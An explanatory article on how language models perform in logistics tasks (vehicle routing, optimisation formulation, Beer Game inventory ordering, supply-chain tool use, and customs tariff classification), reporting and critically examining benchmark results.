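| NCO-LLMs | Language model guides a trained neural solver | 18.49% (under 1 s) | 0.90% (under 1 s) | 1.24% (36 s) |

Having the model write the routes directly gave the worst results on larger problems. With 100 customers, the model's routes were 45% longer than PyVRP's, and with 500, the model produced no valid plan within the limits of the experiment. HeuriGym did much better because it ran each candidate program, returned the results to the model and kept the good programs.

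NCO-LLMs, which use a language model to guide a neural solver, offered the best combination of speed and quality on large problems. The neural solver here was POMO, a separate network trained on many routing problems. With 500 customers, POMO alone had a gap of 20.25%, and the language model's guidance reduced it to 1.24%. With 20 customers, the combined system was 18.49% worse than PyVRP, which needed only 34 seconds, so a local distributor with 20 deliveries a day would have no reason to use it. The survey reports that NCO-LLMs also beat the plain neural solvers at 100 customers, but in its own figures NCO-LLMs had a gap of 0.90%, compared with 0.45% for POMO and 0.64% for Sym-NCO, another neural solver.

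The running times also need careful interpretation because they exclude the time spent waiting for a language model to respond over the internet, and they compare neural solvers on a graphics card with other methods on an ordinary processor. The costs exclude infeasible plans, so a method that failed on hard problems and succeeded on easy ones could have a misleadingly good average, and the gaps don't measure how often a method broke the rules.

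In the second experiment, nine language models wrote heuristics through HeuriGym for six kinds of routing problem, each with 50 customers. The six were the basic problem and versions with split deliveries, return loads, delivery windows, limits on route length, and vehicles that don't have to return to the depot. The models could use 16 sample problems of each kind, and the researchers scored the heuristics on 64 others.

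GPT-5.5's routes had the lowest cost on all six, but its programs ran for between 130 and 619 seconds, while most of the others finished in under ten. On problems with delivery windows, GPT-5.5 reached an average cost of 1,032 in 619 seconds. Qwen3.7-plus came within 5% of that cost in 22 seconds, and GPT-5.4-mini took two seconds, but its routes cost 31% more. A planner who prepares tomorrow's routes overnight can wait ten minutes for a better plan, but that is probably too long for a dispatcher whose truck has just broken down.

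Two small models each failed to produce a valid solution to one kind of problem in ten attempts: DeepSeek-R1 14B failed on problems with delivery windows, and Qwen3.5 9B on problems with return loads. Qwen3.5 9B solved the basic problem with an objective value of 1,912, compared with 666 for GPT-5.5. Its plans obeyed every rule but required almost three times as much driving, so a feasibility check alone would have approved them.

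### From a logistics problem to solver code

A dispatcher's request, unlike a random routing problem, does not come with its rules already stated. The LogiOR benchmark tests whether a system can supply the formulation. *ORThought* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces the benchmark, which consists of 92 logistics and transport problems. An operations research expert wrote a formulation and solver code for each problem, two other experts reviewed them, and a solver verified the best value. A system succeeds if its own code reaches that value.

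With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now old model, a simple prompt succeeded 33.34% of the time. The researchers' own system, ORThought, raised this to 46.01%. One of its agents writes the formulation and the code, and another runs the code and repairs it. Routing was among the hardest categories. ORThought scored highest of the methods compared, with nine successes in 42 attempts on 14 routing problems (21.43%). On packing problems it reached 88.89%.

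Constraints caused more errors than any other part of the formulation. The model wrote constraints incorrectly more often than it left them out. The repair agent couldn't help with most of these errors because it acts only when the code crashes. It got 25 of 31 crashing programs to run, but only 11 of those gave the right optimum. The other 14 no longer failed obviously, but they still didn't give the right answer. Yang and colleagues use the term "silent failure" for an incorrect formulation that still runs.

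Newer models do better on the LogiOR benchmark. In *OptiAgent* (July 2026), Monteiro, Fagundes and colleagues reported scores of 60.87% for GPT-5.4 with a simple procedure and 70.65% for the OptiAgent system, which divides the work among six agents and sends detected errors back for correction. LogiOR was still the hardest of the four benchmarks they used. A more detailed prompt on how to structure a formulation lowered GPT-5.4's score to 54.35%, although it had helped the older GPT-5.2. A company that changes models would therefore need to retest its existing prompts.

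All these scores count a matching optimal value as a success, but a wrong formulation can also produce a match, as the example of the 12-pallet vehicle shows. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Experts examined 6,292 formulations and programs that 13 models wrote for a range of optimisation problems. For some models, up to 31.1% of the outputs with the correct optimal value still contained an error. OptiAgent's 70.65% may therefore overstate how many of its formulations were correct.

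*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to paid work, with 31 tasks from commercial optimisation projects in ten industrial settings and the clients' original documents and data. The agents could question a simulated client about missing facts. Hidden programs based on the client's requirements checked each plan, and the researchers compared its quality with that of a solution by human experts that the client had accepted. Each of the 11 models attempted each task five times, because a model's answers can vary between runs.

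Grok 4.6 had the highest share of feasible results at 88.39%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.52%, and the lowest share was 45.16%. The models' average quality on feasible plans ranged from 96.92% to 101.01% of the expert level, although each average covers a different set of tasks.

The researchers also calculated an overall score, in which an infeasible plan counts as zero. Grok 4.6 scores 0.8839 × 0.9792 ≈ 0.866, compared with 1 for the experts. About 86% of the shortfall comes from plans that broke a rule, and the rest from feasible plans that were worse than the experts'. The tasks go well beyond routing, so none of these figures is an error rate for delivery plans. But they suggest that a company using a current model would gain more by catching broken rules than by looking for slightly cheaper plans.

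*ORAgentBench* (2026) reports a pass rate of 32.71% for GPT-5.3-Codex on a different set of 107 tasks. Its agents had 45 minutes for each task, and their programs then had five minutes to find a solution. The large difference from Wang and colleagues' results probably reflects different tasks and scoring as well as newer models, so it doesn't show how much models improved in four months.

Several groups have tried using another language model to catch semantic errors. In *Opt-Verifier* (2026), one agent describes the solver's answer in plain language and another looks for logical or mathematical mistakes in the description. Such a checker might well notice a plan that loads 12 pallets on a 10-pallet vehicle. It might also reject good plans, and *ORPilot* (2026) warns that a false alarm could make a system replace a correct solution with a wrong one.

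*ORSMT* (2026) documents a false alarm of this kind. A system had assigned companies to stores at a total cost of 34, and formal checks proved that no cheaper assignment existed. A reproduction of Opt-Verifier rejected the answer and proposed an alternative, whose cost it also calculated as 34 but which actually costs 37. In Li and colleagues' tests, a checker that made a single model call raised at least one false alarm on 52% of 484 correct formulations. Their specialised multi-agent system did so on 15%. Such tools can help an expert decide what to read first, but they are too unreliable to approve a plan alone.

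### A feasibility check built from the order records

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A program needs a single pass through the stops, plus the facts about orders and vehicles. It should read those facts directly from the company's records, as follows:

1. Load today's customers, demands and delivery windows from the order records, and the vehicles and their capacities from the fleet records. Take nothing from the language model except the plan.
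2. Count each customer's appearances in the plan. Reject the plan if a customer with an order appears zero times or more than once, or if it includes a stop with no order.
3. Reject the plan if any route fails to start and end at the depot, or uses a vehicle that is unavailable or already on another route.
4. Add up the recorded demands on each route. Reject the plan if the total exceeds the vehicle's capacity.
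5. Where customers have delivery windows, go through the stops in order. Calculate each arrival from the last departure and the travel time, add waiting time if the vehicle is early, and reject the plan if it is late.
6. Recalculate the total cost from the company's own distance table. Send the plan to an employee if the result differs from the cost the system reported.
7. Release the plan only if it passes every test. Otherwise name the route or customer that failed.

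Step 4 rejects the 22-km plan because it puts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 pallets on a vehicle that holds 10. The 28-km plan passes.

A check generated from the language model's formulation would have approved both plans, as with the late hospital delivery in the earlier example. Such a check can also miss wrong numbers. Suppose the model kept the capacity rule but copied C's demand as 1 pallet instead of 3. The eastbound load would appear to be 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, and both the solver and a check that used the model's figures would accept it. A check that used the order records would get 12. Wang and colleagues likewise built their checkers from the client's requirements and hid them from the agents.

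The order records are less independent if a language model entered them. An agent like C.H. Robinson's, which reads emailed orders, could record 1 pallet where the customer wrote 3, and the feasibility check would then read the wrong number in step 1. To catch the error, the company would have to compare the record with another source, such as the customer's confirmation or the warehouse's count. The company should also test the check before relying on it, by giving it plans with a known fault, such as an overloaded vehicle or a missing customer.

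A plan can pass the check and still be longer than necessary. If the model had recorded the vehicles' capacity as 7 pallets, the solver would have put A and C on one route and sent separate vehicles to B and D, for a total of 30 km. That plan obeys all the real rules but is 2 km longer than it needs to be. A wrong objective can do more damage. *VeriSimpl* (2026) describes a case in which a model left raw material costs out of a profit calculation, so the solver maximised the wrong quantity. To detect such errors in routine work, a company can give the original records to a conventional routing program that its staff have already tested, and compare the costs of the two plans. A new plan that costs much less is as suspect as one that costs much more.

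The check also cannot detect gaps or errors in the records. If the order has C's old address, the plan will pass and the driver will arrive at an empty building. Validating the address when the order comes in may not help, since the old building still exists, but asking the customer to confirm it would. False position data can also let a bad plan pass if the company uses it to decide which vehicles are available. The database may also lack some rules, for example that a customer's yard is too small for a long trailer. Drivers often know these things, and the company can add them after the first failed delivery.

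A closed road is different because the records may have been right when the solver ran. The travel table still lists C as 5 km away, but the driver faces a 20 km detour. Live traffic data can update the table, or a dispatcher can act on a driver's call. Either way, the company must recheck the revised plan, since moving C to another vehicle may overload that vehicle.

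## Ordering agents in the Beer Game

A dispatcher can test a route plan against the day's orders before any truck leaves. A stock order is harder to check in advance, because the right quantity depends on future sales and on how much the supplier delivers. Researchers have therefore tested ordering agents in simulations, often in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise about a supply chain of four firms. In experiments from May 2026, language models ran the chain at a lower average cost than student teams did. But when the same model repeated the same game, the cost of a single run could be more than twice that model's average.

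### Four firms and a delay

According to *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, Jay Forrester developed the Beer Game in the 1950s to explain puzzling production swings at General Electric. A retailer buys beer from a wholesaler, who buys from a distributor, who buys from a factory. Each week, every player decides only how many cases to order from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The standard rules, set out in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017), bar players from communicating or sharing their stock and cost figures during the game.

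In the version for language models, each case a firm holds in stock costs it 0.50 a week, and each case it owes its customer costs 1.00. According to the retailer's instructions, an order takes a week to reach the wholesaler, and the goods arrive two weeks after the wholesaler ships them. A retailer who runs short and orders more today therefore waits about three weeks for the goods, and the backlog may grow in the meantime.

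Customers usually buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. Within a few rounds, swings in stock and backlogs appear and grow along the chain, as *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (2022) describes. The growth of order swings from one firm to the next is the bullwhip effect. If q_k stands for the orders of firm k, and firm k − 1 is its customer, the effect is present when

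```
Var_t(q_k) / Var_t(q_k−1) > 1
```

where Var_t is the variance over the weeks of one game, a measure of how far the orders spread around their average.

A reasonable ordering rule can produce the effect without any panic. Suppose each firm adds up its stock and the goods on their way, subtracts what it owes, and orders enough to bring the total up to three weeks of demand, assuming each week will be like the latest one. While customers buy 4 cases a week, every firm aims for 12. When customers start buying 8, the retailer wants 24 but has 12 − 8 = 4, so it orders 20. The wholesaler now expects to sell 20 a week and wants 60, but has 12 − 20 = −8, so it orders 68. By the same arithmetic, the distributor orders 260 and the factory starts making 1,028. This example ignores the delay in passing orders up the chain. A week later the retailer orders only 8, and the wholesaler orders nothing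 because it already has far too much on order.

A more cautious forecast helps a great deal. If each firm moves its forecast only a quarter of the way towards the latest order, the factory starts producing about 42 cases instead of 1,028.

Human players often do worse than the rule. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) describes them as panicking, hoarding and overreacting. In a game for new MBA students at MIT, one nervous team ordered 10,000 cases and ran up $213,000 in imaginary carrying costs, according to Magzter's *The Only College Beer Game That Matters*. Players who forget about goods already on the way can reorder the same missing cases every week until they arrive.

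### Thirty games with the same agents

Long and colleagues had four agents, all using the same language model, play the four positions. They reported costs up to 67% below those of Georgia Tech undergraduates. According to Georgia Tech, the *Harvard Business Review* published their article as "The Age of Autonomous Supply Chains Has Arrived", although they write in the manuscript that the day has arrived "at least in the lab".

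The team's more technical account, from May 2026, raises the largest saving to 80% and covers in much more detail how the results vary. The researchers ran each setup 30 times with identical demand, instructions and rules. The table shows their results for 25-week games. Variation is the standard deviation of total cost divided by its mean.

| Who placed the orders | Mean cost | Worst game | Variation |
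|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |
| Six student teams | 6,739 | 14,755 | not reported |

The student row leaves out a seventh team, which the researchers excluded as an anomaly. The six totals they list actually average 6,239.

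In their text, the researchers report variation of 13% to 46% of mean cost. That range fits their 20-week games without a cap, but their table of 20-week games also shows variation as low as 6% for one capped model, and the 25-week results go up to 52%. The 13% belongs to GPT-4o mini, an older model whose 20-week games cost 7,093 on average, more than twice the students' 3,207. Its results varied little because they were nearly always bad, so a buyer needs to see both the mean and the variation.

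Long and colleagues found that Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 failed to give their decision in the required format more than 25% of the time. A company would have to decide what its software does when this happens, since repeating last week's order and ordering nothing can both be wrong.

### Agent bullwhip

The classical measure compares different weeks of one game. To measure reliability, the researchers compared the same week across repeated games. If q_k,t(r) is the order that firm k places in week t of run r, the run-to-run variance is

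```
σ²_k,t = Var_r( q_k,t(r) )
```

They call it "agent bullwhip" when this variance grows from one firm to the next (σ²_k,t > σ²_k−1,t) or from one week to the next at the same firm (σ²_k,t+1 > σ²_k,t).

Suppose the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases in week 10 of three runs of the same game, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. Both average 8 cases, but the retailer's variance is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67 and the wholesaler's is (16 + 0 + 16) / 3 ≈ 10.67, which is 16 times as large. A manager who looked only at average orders would miss this difference.

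With Qwen-3 4B, a small model, the variation in orders between runs grew both up the supply chain and over time. In week 15 the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, while those of the distributor and the factory differed widely. The spread at a single firm also grew over the weeks, even as the agents gained practice, because an odd order early in the game changes the stock, backlog and incoming goods on which the agent bases its later orders.

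Some of the variation in orders comes from customers and some from the agents. With D for the path of customer demand, a standard identity separates the two:

```
Var(q) = Var_D( E[q | D] ) + E_D[ Var(q | D) ]
```

The first term measures how much the average order changes when demand changes. The second measures how much orders still vary when demand stays the same, which comes from the agents' own decisions. To isolate the second term, the researchers fixed demand at 4 cases in every week of every run, which makes the first term zero. Orders still varied, and again they varied most upstream and late in the game.

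A simplified model in the same work shows how a little randomness can grow so much. Each firm follows the ordering rule from the earlier example, except that its target contains a random element with variance s². For firm k, counting up from the retailer as firm 1, the part of the order variance that comes from decisions is at least

```
V_k ≥ 2 · Σ s_j² · Γ^(k−j)      summed over firms j = 1 to k
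Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)
```

Here θ is the number of weeks of demand the firm wants to cover, and λ is the fraction by which its forecast moves towards the latest order. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.5, Γ = 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. If only the retailer's target is random, with a variance of 1, the variance of orders is at least 2 for the retailer, 14 for the wholesaler, 98 for the distributor and 686 for the factory. The model allows negative orders, which the game doesn't, so these figures show how variance compounds along the chain but are not predictions of real orders.

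### The remedies

The researchers gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked any order that exceeded the remaining funds, a hard limit like the price limits on some commercial booking agents. The researchers also tried showing the agents the current week's customer demand, which normally only the retailer sees. The table shows mean costs in 20-week games, where the student average was 3,207.

| Model | No remedy | Spending cap | Current demand shared | Both |
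|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 | not reported |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 | 1,063 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 728 | 708 | 678 | 652 |

The cap reduced costs by 39% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen2.5 3B, whose costs were already low. It did less for consistency in the two newer, more erratic models. Variation fell from 46% to 37% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 42% to 39% for GPT-5 mini. In the 25-week games with Qwen-3 4B, the cap cut the mean cost by 22% and the worst cost by 45%.

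A cap works because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. An agent that tries to order 500 cases to clear a backlog of 20 can't buy them, so the next firm has no such order to overreact to. The right limit is hard to choose, though. In the 25-week experiment, the researchers capped spending at twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance would be 4 × 4 + 21 × 8 = 184 cases. A company doesn't know next season's total, so it could set a cap that lets a ruinous order through or one that keeps the agent from responding to a real rise in sales. A budget for the whole season also leaves room for one very large order in the first week, so a company would probably want a limit on each order as well.

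**Selective data sharing.** Telling the agents the current customer demand cut costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility increased the reduction for GPT-4o mini to 69%, but the newer models did worse than with current demand alone. Information about stock levels and goods in transit helped little and often made the swings larger. This is surprising because people often make the mistake of forgetting goods in transit, and it suggests that a company should test each piece of data before giving it to an agent. When a cap was already in place, sharing demand reduced GPT-5 mini's costs almost no further.

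The researchers also rewrote the agents' objective more specifically. They call the effect on the advanced models negligible, but in their results GPT-5 mini's mean cost rose from 2,142 to 2,620. Some of that 22% increase may be chance, since results varied so much between runs. Still, a company that changes an agent's instructions should repeat its tests.

Majority voting is a common way to make a language model more consistent. The model answers the same question several times, and the most frequent answer is used. The team did this for every order, first with 10 answers and then with 100. Neither version removed the large differences between runs or the extreme orders.

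Voting helps when a model usually gives the right answer. The researchers conclude that these models have no stable ordering policy, and that they overreact to backlogs and neglect goods in transit. If 90 of 100 answers are too high, voting makes the final order too high more consistently. If a model is split almost evenly between ordering 10 cases and ordering 40, voting may produce 10 in one game and 40 in the next. Voting also does not reduce the amplification. In the numerical example above, cutting the variance of the retailer's target to a tenth would still leave a variance of at least 68.6 at the factory.

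**Further training** changed the ordering policy itself. Qwen-3 4B played groups of simulated games, and the team compared costs within each group and adjusted the model to make decisions with lower costs than their counterparts more likely. The best version scored each decision by the firm's costs from that week to the end of the game, so it could penalize an order for a glut that arrived weeks later. Training used random demand, while the test used the standard step in demand from 4 to 8.

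After training, mean cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the highest cost in 30 games fell from 2,847 to 1,353. No order reached 100 cases, although the agents had no cap on order size. Adding a cap to the trained model improved results only slightly more.

Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone made the agents do worse than no training. The successful version also judged each decision by the firm's own costs, but all four positions trained one shared model, which seems to be the important difference. A single company with its own warehouses and factory could train a shared model, but four independent firms would have to pool cost data that they normally keep from their suppliers and customers.

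### Average savings and bad runs

The 80% saving comes from Qwen2.5 3B with a cap and shared demand, which had a mean cost of 652, compared with 3,207 for the students. This counts against the researchers' claim that choosing a capable model matters most, because the tiny Qwen2.5 3B beat GPT-5 mini in every arrangement they tried. Skill at this game does not seem to follow general ability closely, so a company can't choose an ordering agent by its reputation on other tasks.

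The student average is also skewed, because four of the 11 teams account for about three-quarters of the total cost. The median team's cost was 1,735, which is less than the average for GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick without help. This compares a median with a mean, and the agents' medians may be lower than their means too. But the saving over a typical team is probably much smaller than the headline figure suggests, at least for agents without a cap or extra data.

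The comparison favours the agents on bad outcomes. The researchers excluded one student team that spent 208,920 in 20 weeks, which would have raised the student average to about 20,350. No agent result in the 25-week table comes near that team's total, so the experiments don't support the idea that people are safer than agents.

A human buyer who panicked would usually affect only the products she manages, but a company can use the same agent for everything it sells. If one game in 30 goes badly and each product behaves like a separate game, a distributor with 3,000 products would have about 100 bad sequences of orders under way at once. Thirty test games can also miss rare disasters. If an agent places a ruinous order in one game out of 50, the chance that 30 games contain none is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

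The results reasonably support letting an agent order within a firm limit after many repeated trials on the company's own sales history, but only weakly support giving it unlimited purchasing authority. Long and colleagues advise executives to begin with constrained pilots.

### What the game leaves out

Each firm in the Beer Game sells one product and has one supplier. There are no promotions, price changes or spoiled goods, and customers wait when beer is out of stock. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes lost sales, where the customer goes elsewhere, as the norm in practice. An agent that has learned to tolerate a backlog because it costs 1.00 a week might do badly in a shop where the customer never comes back.

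The standard demand pattern is also well known, and the agents' instructions name the game. A model may have learned in training that customers double their orders in week five. Nobody has shown that this happened, but tests on a company's private sales data would rule out this possibility. The objection applies less to the further training, which used random demand.

Undergraduates are a convenient but undemanding comparison group. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* notes that companies already use conventional inventory models to recommend orders. By 2017, researchers had also trained a neural network to play the Beer Game without a language model. An operator deciding whether to buy an agent needs to know whether it beats the ordering software already in use, which a comparison with students can't show.

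Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick, so their costs are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. Other work does find differences in stability between models. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, found DeepSeek the most consistent, followed by Qwen and Llama, and found that adding a more capable model to a group of Llama agents improved both stability and total performance. *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* reports that DeepSeek and ChatGPT agents can be short-sighted and self-interested, making the supply chain less efficient.

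### Following a procedure with tools

A Beer Game agent's instructions list its stock and backlog every week. In a company, an agent may first have to collect such facts from several databases. *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) tested whether models can do this for online retail orders.

The benchmark has 435 questions about supply chain knowledge and a separate set of tasks with software tools. In these tasks, a model investigates a customer's order in a simulated database. One order can split into several fulfilment orders, and each of those into several warehouse orders. The model has to find them all, check each status, and look up the reason for any cancellation or error. The easiest tasks take fewer than 15 steps and the hardest more than 25, with up to seven different tools. A script that follows the correct procedure collects the true answers, and the score measures whether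 the model retrieved the same information.

The researchers tested each model on the tasks with only a description of the tools, and again with a written procedure from supply chain experts. They also tested some models with their own method, SupChain-ReAct, which uses no written procedure. The model makes five separate attempts, alternating between reasoning and using a tool, and the final answer is chosen by majority vote.

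| Model | Tools only | With written procedure | SupChain-ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 46.93% | 86.73% | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 35.71% | 84.69% | not reported |
| Claude 4 Opus | 26.53% | 34.69% | 75.51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.22% | 37.56% | 72.44% |
| GPT-4o | 20.40% | 16.32% | 40.81% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.24% | 10.20% | not reported |

The written procedure helped the GPT-5 models most, raising GPT-5's score on the hardest tasks from 14.3% to 88.6%. Several other models read the same procedure but stopped partway through, even when the instructions demanded complete coverage. Guan and colleagues call this a "good-enough stopping rule". Their paper gives two sets of scores for Kimi-K2 with the procedure, about 5% and 6% on the two harder levels in one place and 53% and 57% in another. The lower set agrees with the model's overall score.

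Voting contributed little here too. Claude 4 Opus reached 70.43% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.53% with a single attempt, so most of their improvement came from how they worked through the task.

Knowledge of logistics was a poor predictor of how well models used tools. GPT-4.1 scored highest on the knowledge questions without background documents, at 68.97%, but scored only 12.24% on the tool tasks. A company that tests a model's knowledge of logistics before giving it database access will learn little about whether the model will complete its tasks.

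The models date from 2024 and 2025. The tasks only involved looking things up, so no wrong answer cancelled an order or bought anything, but some of the failures would be hard for a user to notice. In one case, an order had three warehouse orders, and the model checked two and did not mention the third. In another, the model reported a warehouse order as cancelled when the database showed it in transit. An ordering agent that relied on that report would buy replacements for goods already on their way.

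## Customs codes assigned by language models

Someone has to work out a product's customs code from the seller's description, which is often vague or contradictory, whereas a tool can look up the status of a warehouse order in a database. In two research benchmarks from 2025, the best systems got fewer than half of the full American codes right.

### How a code is built

The World Customs Organization maintains the Harmonized System (HS), a numbered list of goods that more than 200 customs administrations use. The first two digits of a code give the chapter, such as 39 for plastics, the first four give the heading, and the first six give the subheading. Countries add their own digits after these, and the full American code has ten. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) counts 99 chapters, about 1,200 headings and several thousand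 subheadings. The research team includes staff of the Chinese customs service.

Legal notes and a set of general rules determine which heading applies when several seem to fit. Under one rule, a heading that names a product takes priority over a broader one. Zhang and colleagues therefore put self-adhesive plastic film for phone screens under 3919, which names such film, rather than 3926, "other articles of plastics".

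Customs authorities use the code to set import duty, value-added tax and anti-dumping levies, and to decide whether the goods need a licence or other permission. They also use it to help choose which shipments to inspect. A numbing cream for tattoos might count as a cosmetic (3304.99) or a medicine (3004.90), and medicines usually face stricter import rules. In the United States, the importer must use reasonable care in classifying the goods, whether its own staff, a customs broker or a program proposed the code.

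### The wrong code for a pair of gloves

*HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan et al., 2025) describes an online listing for pink disposable gloves. The listing's title describes them as both nitrile, a synthetic rubber, and latex, but its material field lists PVC, a plastic. One of the agents tested chose a code for rubber gloves, while the paper's experts chose one for plastic gloves.

| Digits | Agent's code | Experts' code |
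|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40: rubber | 39: plastics |
| 4 | 4015: clothing and accessories of vulcanised rubber | 3926: other articles of plastics |
| 6 | 4015.19: gloves, other than surgical | 3926.20: clothing and accessories, including gloves |
| 8 | 4015.19.10: seamless | 3926.20.10: seamless |
| 10 | 4015.19.1010: disposable | 3926.20.1020: disposable |

The agent chose the wrong chapter at the first step because it relied on the title to identify the gloves as nitrile. Within that chapter, it described their other features correctly. It noted that PVC gloves would belong in Chapter 39 and cited two American customs rulings on nitrile gloves, but rulings on how to classify nitrile gloves are not evidence that these gloves are nitrile.

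The agent's code was also obsolete. Checking the current tariff would have shown this, but the agent might then have switched to the newer code for disposable rubber gloves, which is still for the wrong material. Yang and colleagues say that an expert would trust the material field over the title. A broker with a real shipment should ask the seller or have a sample tested, because the listing isn't enough to establish what the gloves are made of.

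The cost of a wrong code depends on the duty rates. Thomson Reuters' *From hours to minutes* notes that these can change at any time, so the rates here are invented. If the wrong code carries a duty of 3% and the right one 10%, an importer of gloves worth $40,000 pays $1,200 instead of $4,000. If the company stores the code in its catalogue and imports the same quantity every month, it owes 24 × $2,800 = $67,200 after two years. Section 592 of the Tariff Act of 1930 also allows a penalty for negligence of up to twice the lost duty, here $134,400, or the value of the goods if that is lower. If the two rates were reversed, the importer would overpay by $2,800 a month and might never notice.

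### What the benchmarks measured

HSCodeComp contains 632 listings from a large online marketplace. Two experts coded each product, and a senior expert settled disagreements. In *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) used 18,731 rulings, letters in which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) tells an importer or broker which code applies. They kept 200 rulings for the final test and trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B, also called ATLAS, on most of the rest.

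| Products | System | Six digits correct | Ten digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSCodeComp | Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.25% | 11.23% |
| HSCodeComp | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.02% | 24.21% |
| HSCodeComp | GPT-5 | 59.97% | 29.27% |
| HSCodeComp | GPT-5 as an agent with search tools | 62.38% | 46.83% |
| HSCodeComp | Zhang and colleagues' system | 64.2% | not tested |
| ATLAS | Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking | 31.0% | 13.5% |
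| ATLAS | GPT-5 Thinking | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ATLAS | Trained ATLAS model | 57.5% | 40.0% |

The first four rows are for models that could also see the product's picture. Newer models may do better than these.

Yang and colleagues report that experienced human experts are 95.0% accurate on ten-digit codes, but don't explain how they measured this. Human experts also wrote the answer key, so the figure may partly reflect agreement among people who work in the same way. When another expert recoded a tenth of the products, the codes differed for 2% of them. Yuvraj and Devarakonda report no comparison with humans.

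The ATLAS products are probably harder to classify than average in one respect, since companies tend to request rulings when the code is unclear. They are easier in another, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the product descriptions from rulings that already contained the answer. A description may therefore include exactly the details that decide the code, which a supplier's email often omits.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that classifies a product in six fixed stages, from extracting its material and function to citing the legal notes that support the code. The system assigns Chinese tariff codes and the HSCodeComp benchmark uses US ones, so they compared only the six digits that the two countries share. They audited the 226 products where the system's code differed from the benchmark's. Another language model assessed each case first, and a customs expert confirmed or overrode its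 assessment. The audit found the system's code better in 96 cases and the benchmark's better in 34. In 83 cases professionals could reasonably disagree, and the remaining 13 had faulty data.

If the 96 and the 13 count as not wrong, the system's accuracy rises to (406 + 96 + 13) / 632 ≈ 81.5%. The paper reports about 85.8%, which doesn't follow from its own counts.

The audit probably overstates the system's accuracy. The researchers were checking their own work, and they examined only the disagreements, so a product still counts as correct if the system and the benchmark gave it the same wrong code. But at least one of their objections looks sound. The benchmark puts the self-adhesive screen film under 3926, although Yang and colleagues classify PVC stickers under 3919 because they are self-adhesive. Given such doubts about the benchmark's answers, a two-point lead on HSCodeComp is weak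 evidence that one system is better than another.

### Why the later digits go wrong

A ten-digit code is right only if every step is right, so errors accumulate. The table shows how often GPT-5 got each step right when it had got all the earlier ones right, calculated from its HSCodeComp scores.

| Step | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with search tools |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 1–2 | 82% | 82% |
| Digits 3–4 | 86% | 88% |
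| Digits 5–6 | 85% | 87% |
| Digits 7–8 | 69% | 84% |
| Digits 9–10 | 71% | 89% |

On its own, GPT-5 scored about 0.29 on ten-digit codes (0.82 × 0.86 × 0.85 × 0.69 × 0.71). Search tools made little difference up to six digits but a large difference after that.

The last four digits are national, and a model can't deduce many of them from the product. One agent correctly recognised a men's polyester T-shirt but gave it the code for women's shirts, 6109.90.1050, instead of the men's code, which ends in 1007. Some of these digits also depend on facts that a product description may omit, such as the price per dozen of imitation jewellery.

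Training on customs rulings also seems to help a model assign the national digits, which are the seventh to tenth. The ATLAS model got 115 products right at six digits and 80 of those (70%) right at ten. GPT-5 Thinking got 111 right at six digits but only 50 of those (45%) right at ten.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *HSGraphAgent* that models working without constraints also often produce codes that don't exist. Their system restricts the model to valid branches of the tariff. This prevents invented codes, but the model can still follow the wrong branch, as the agent did with the gloves.

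### Explanations and rulings as evidence

A classifier may have to consider a product's material, shape and function, and whether it is a part or a complete article. According to Zhang and colleagues, language models often get one of these right, usually the material, and write a fluent explanation that cites rules but ignores the others. Their own system made this mistake with 3D-printer filament made of PLA, a plastic. It chose 3907.70, the code for PLA as a raw material. Every statement in an explanation based on the material could be true, but the code is still wrong because the notes to Chapter 39 classify plastic thread more than 1 mm thick by its shape, under 3916.

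Asking the model again doesn't help much. Yang and colleagues found that a majority vote over as many as 16 attempts brought a negligible gain, and having an agent review its own work lowered its accuracy from 42.72% to 42.57%.

Earlier rulings are better evidence if the products match. Zhang and colleagues cite a system developed with the Korea Customs Service that retrieves past rulings to explain its suggestions. On 925 difficult subheadings, its first three suggestions included the right code 93.9% of the time. But the HSCodeComp experts very rarely found a related ruling for marketplace goods. The American database also includes rulings that CBP has since revoked.

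A system can also find the right text and still choose the wrong heading. Zhang and colleagues' system chose the wrong four-digit heading for 158 products. In 102 of these cases, it had shortlisted the correct heading but ranked another one higher.

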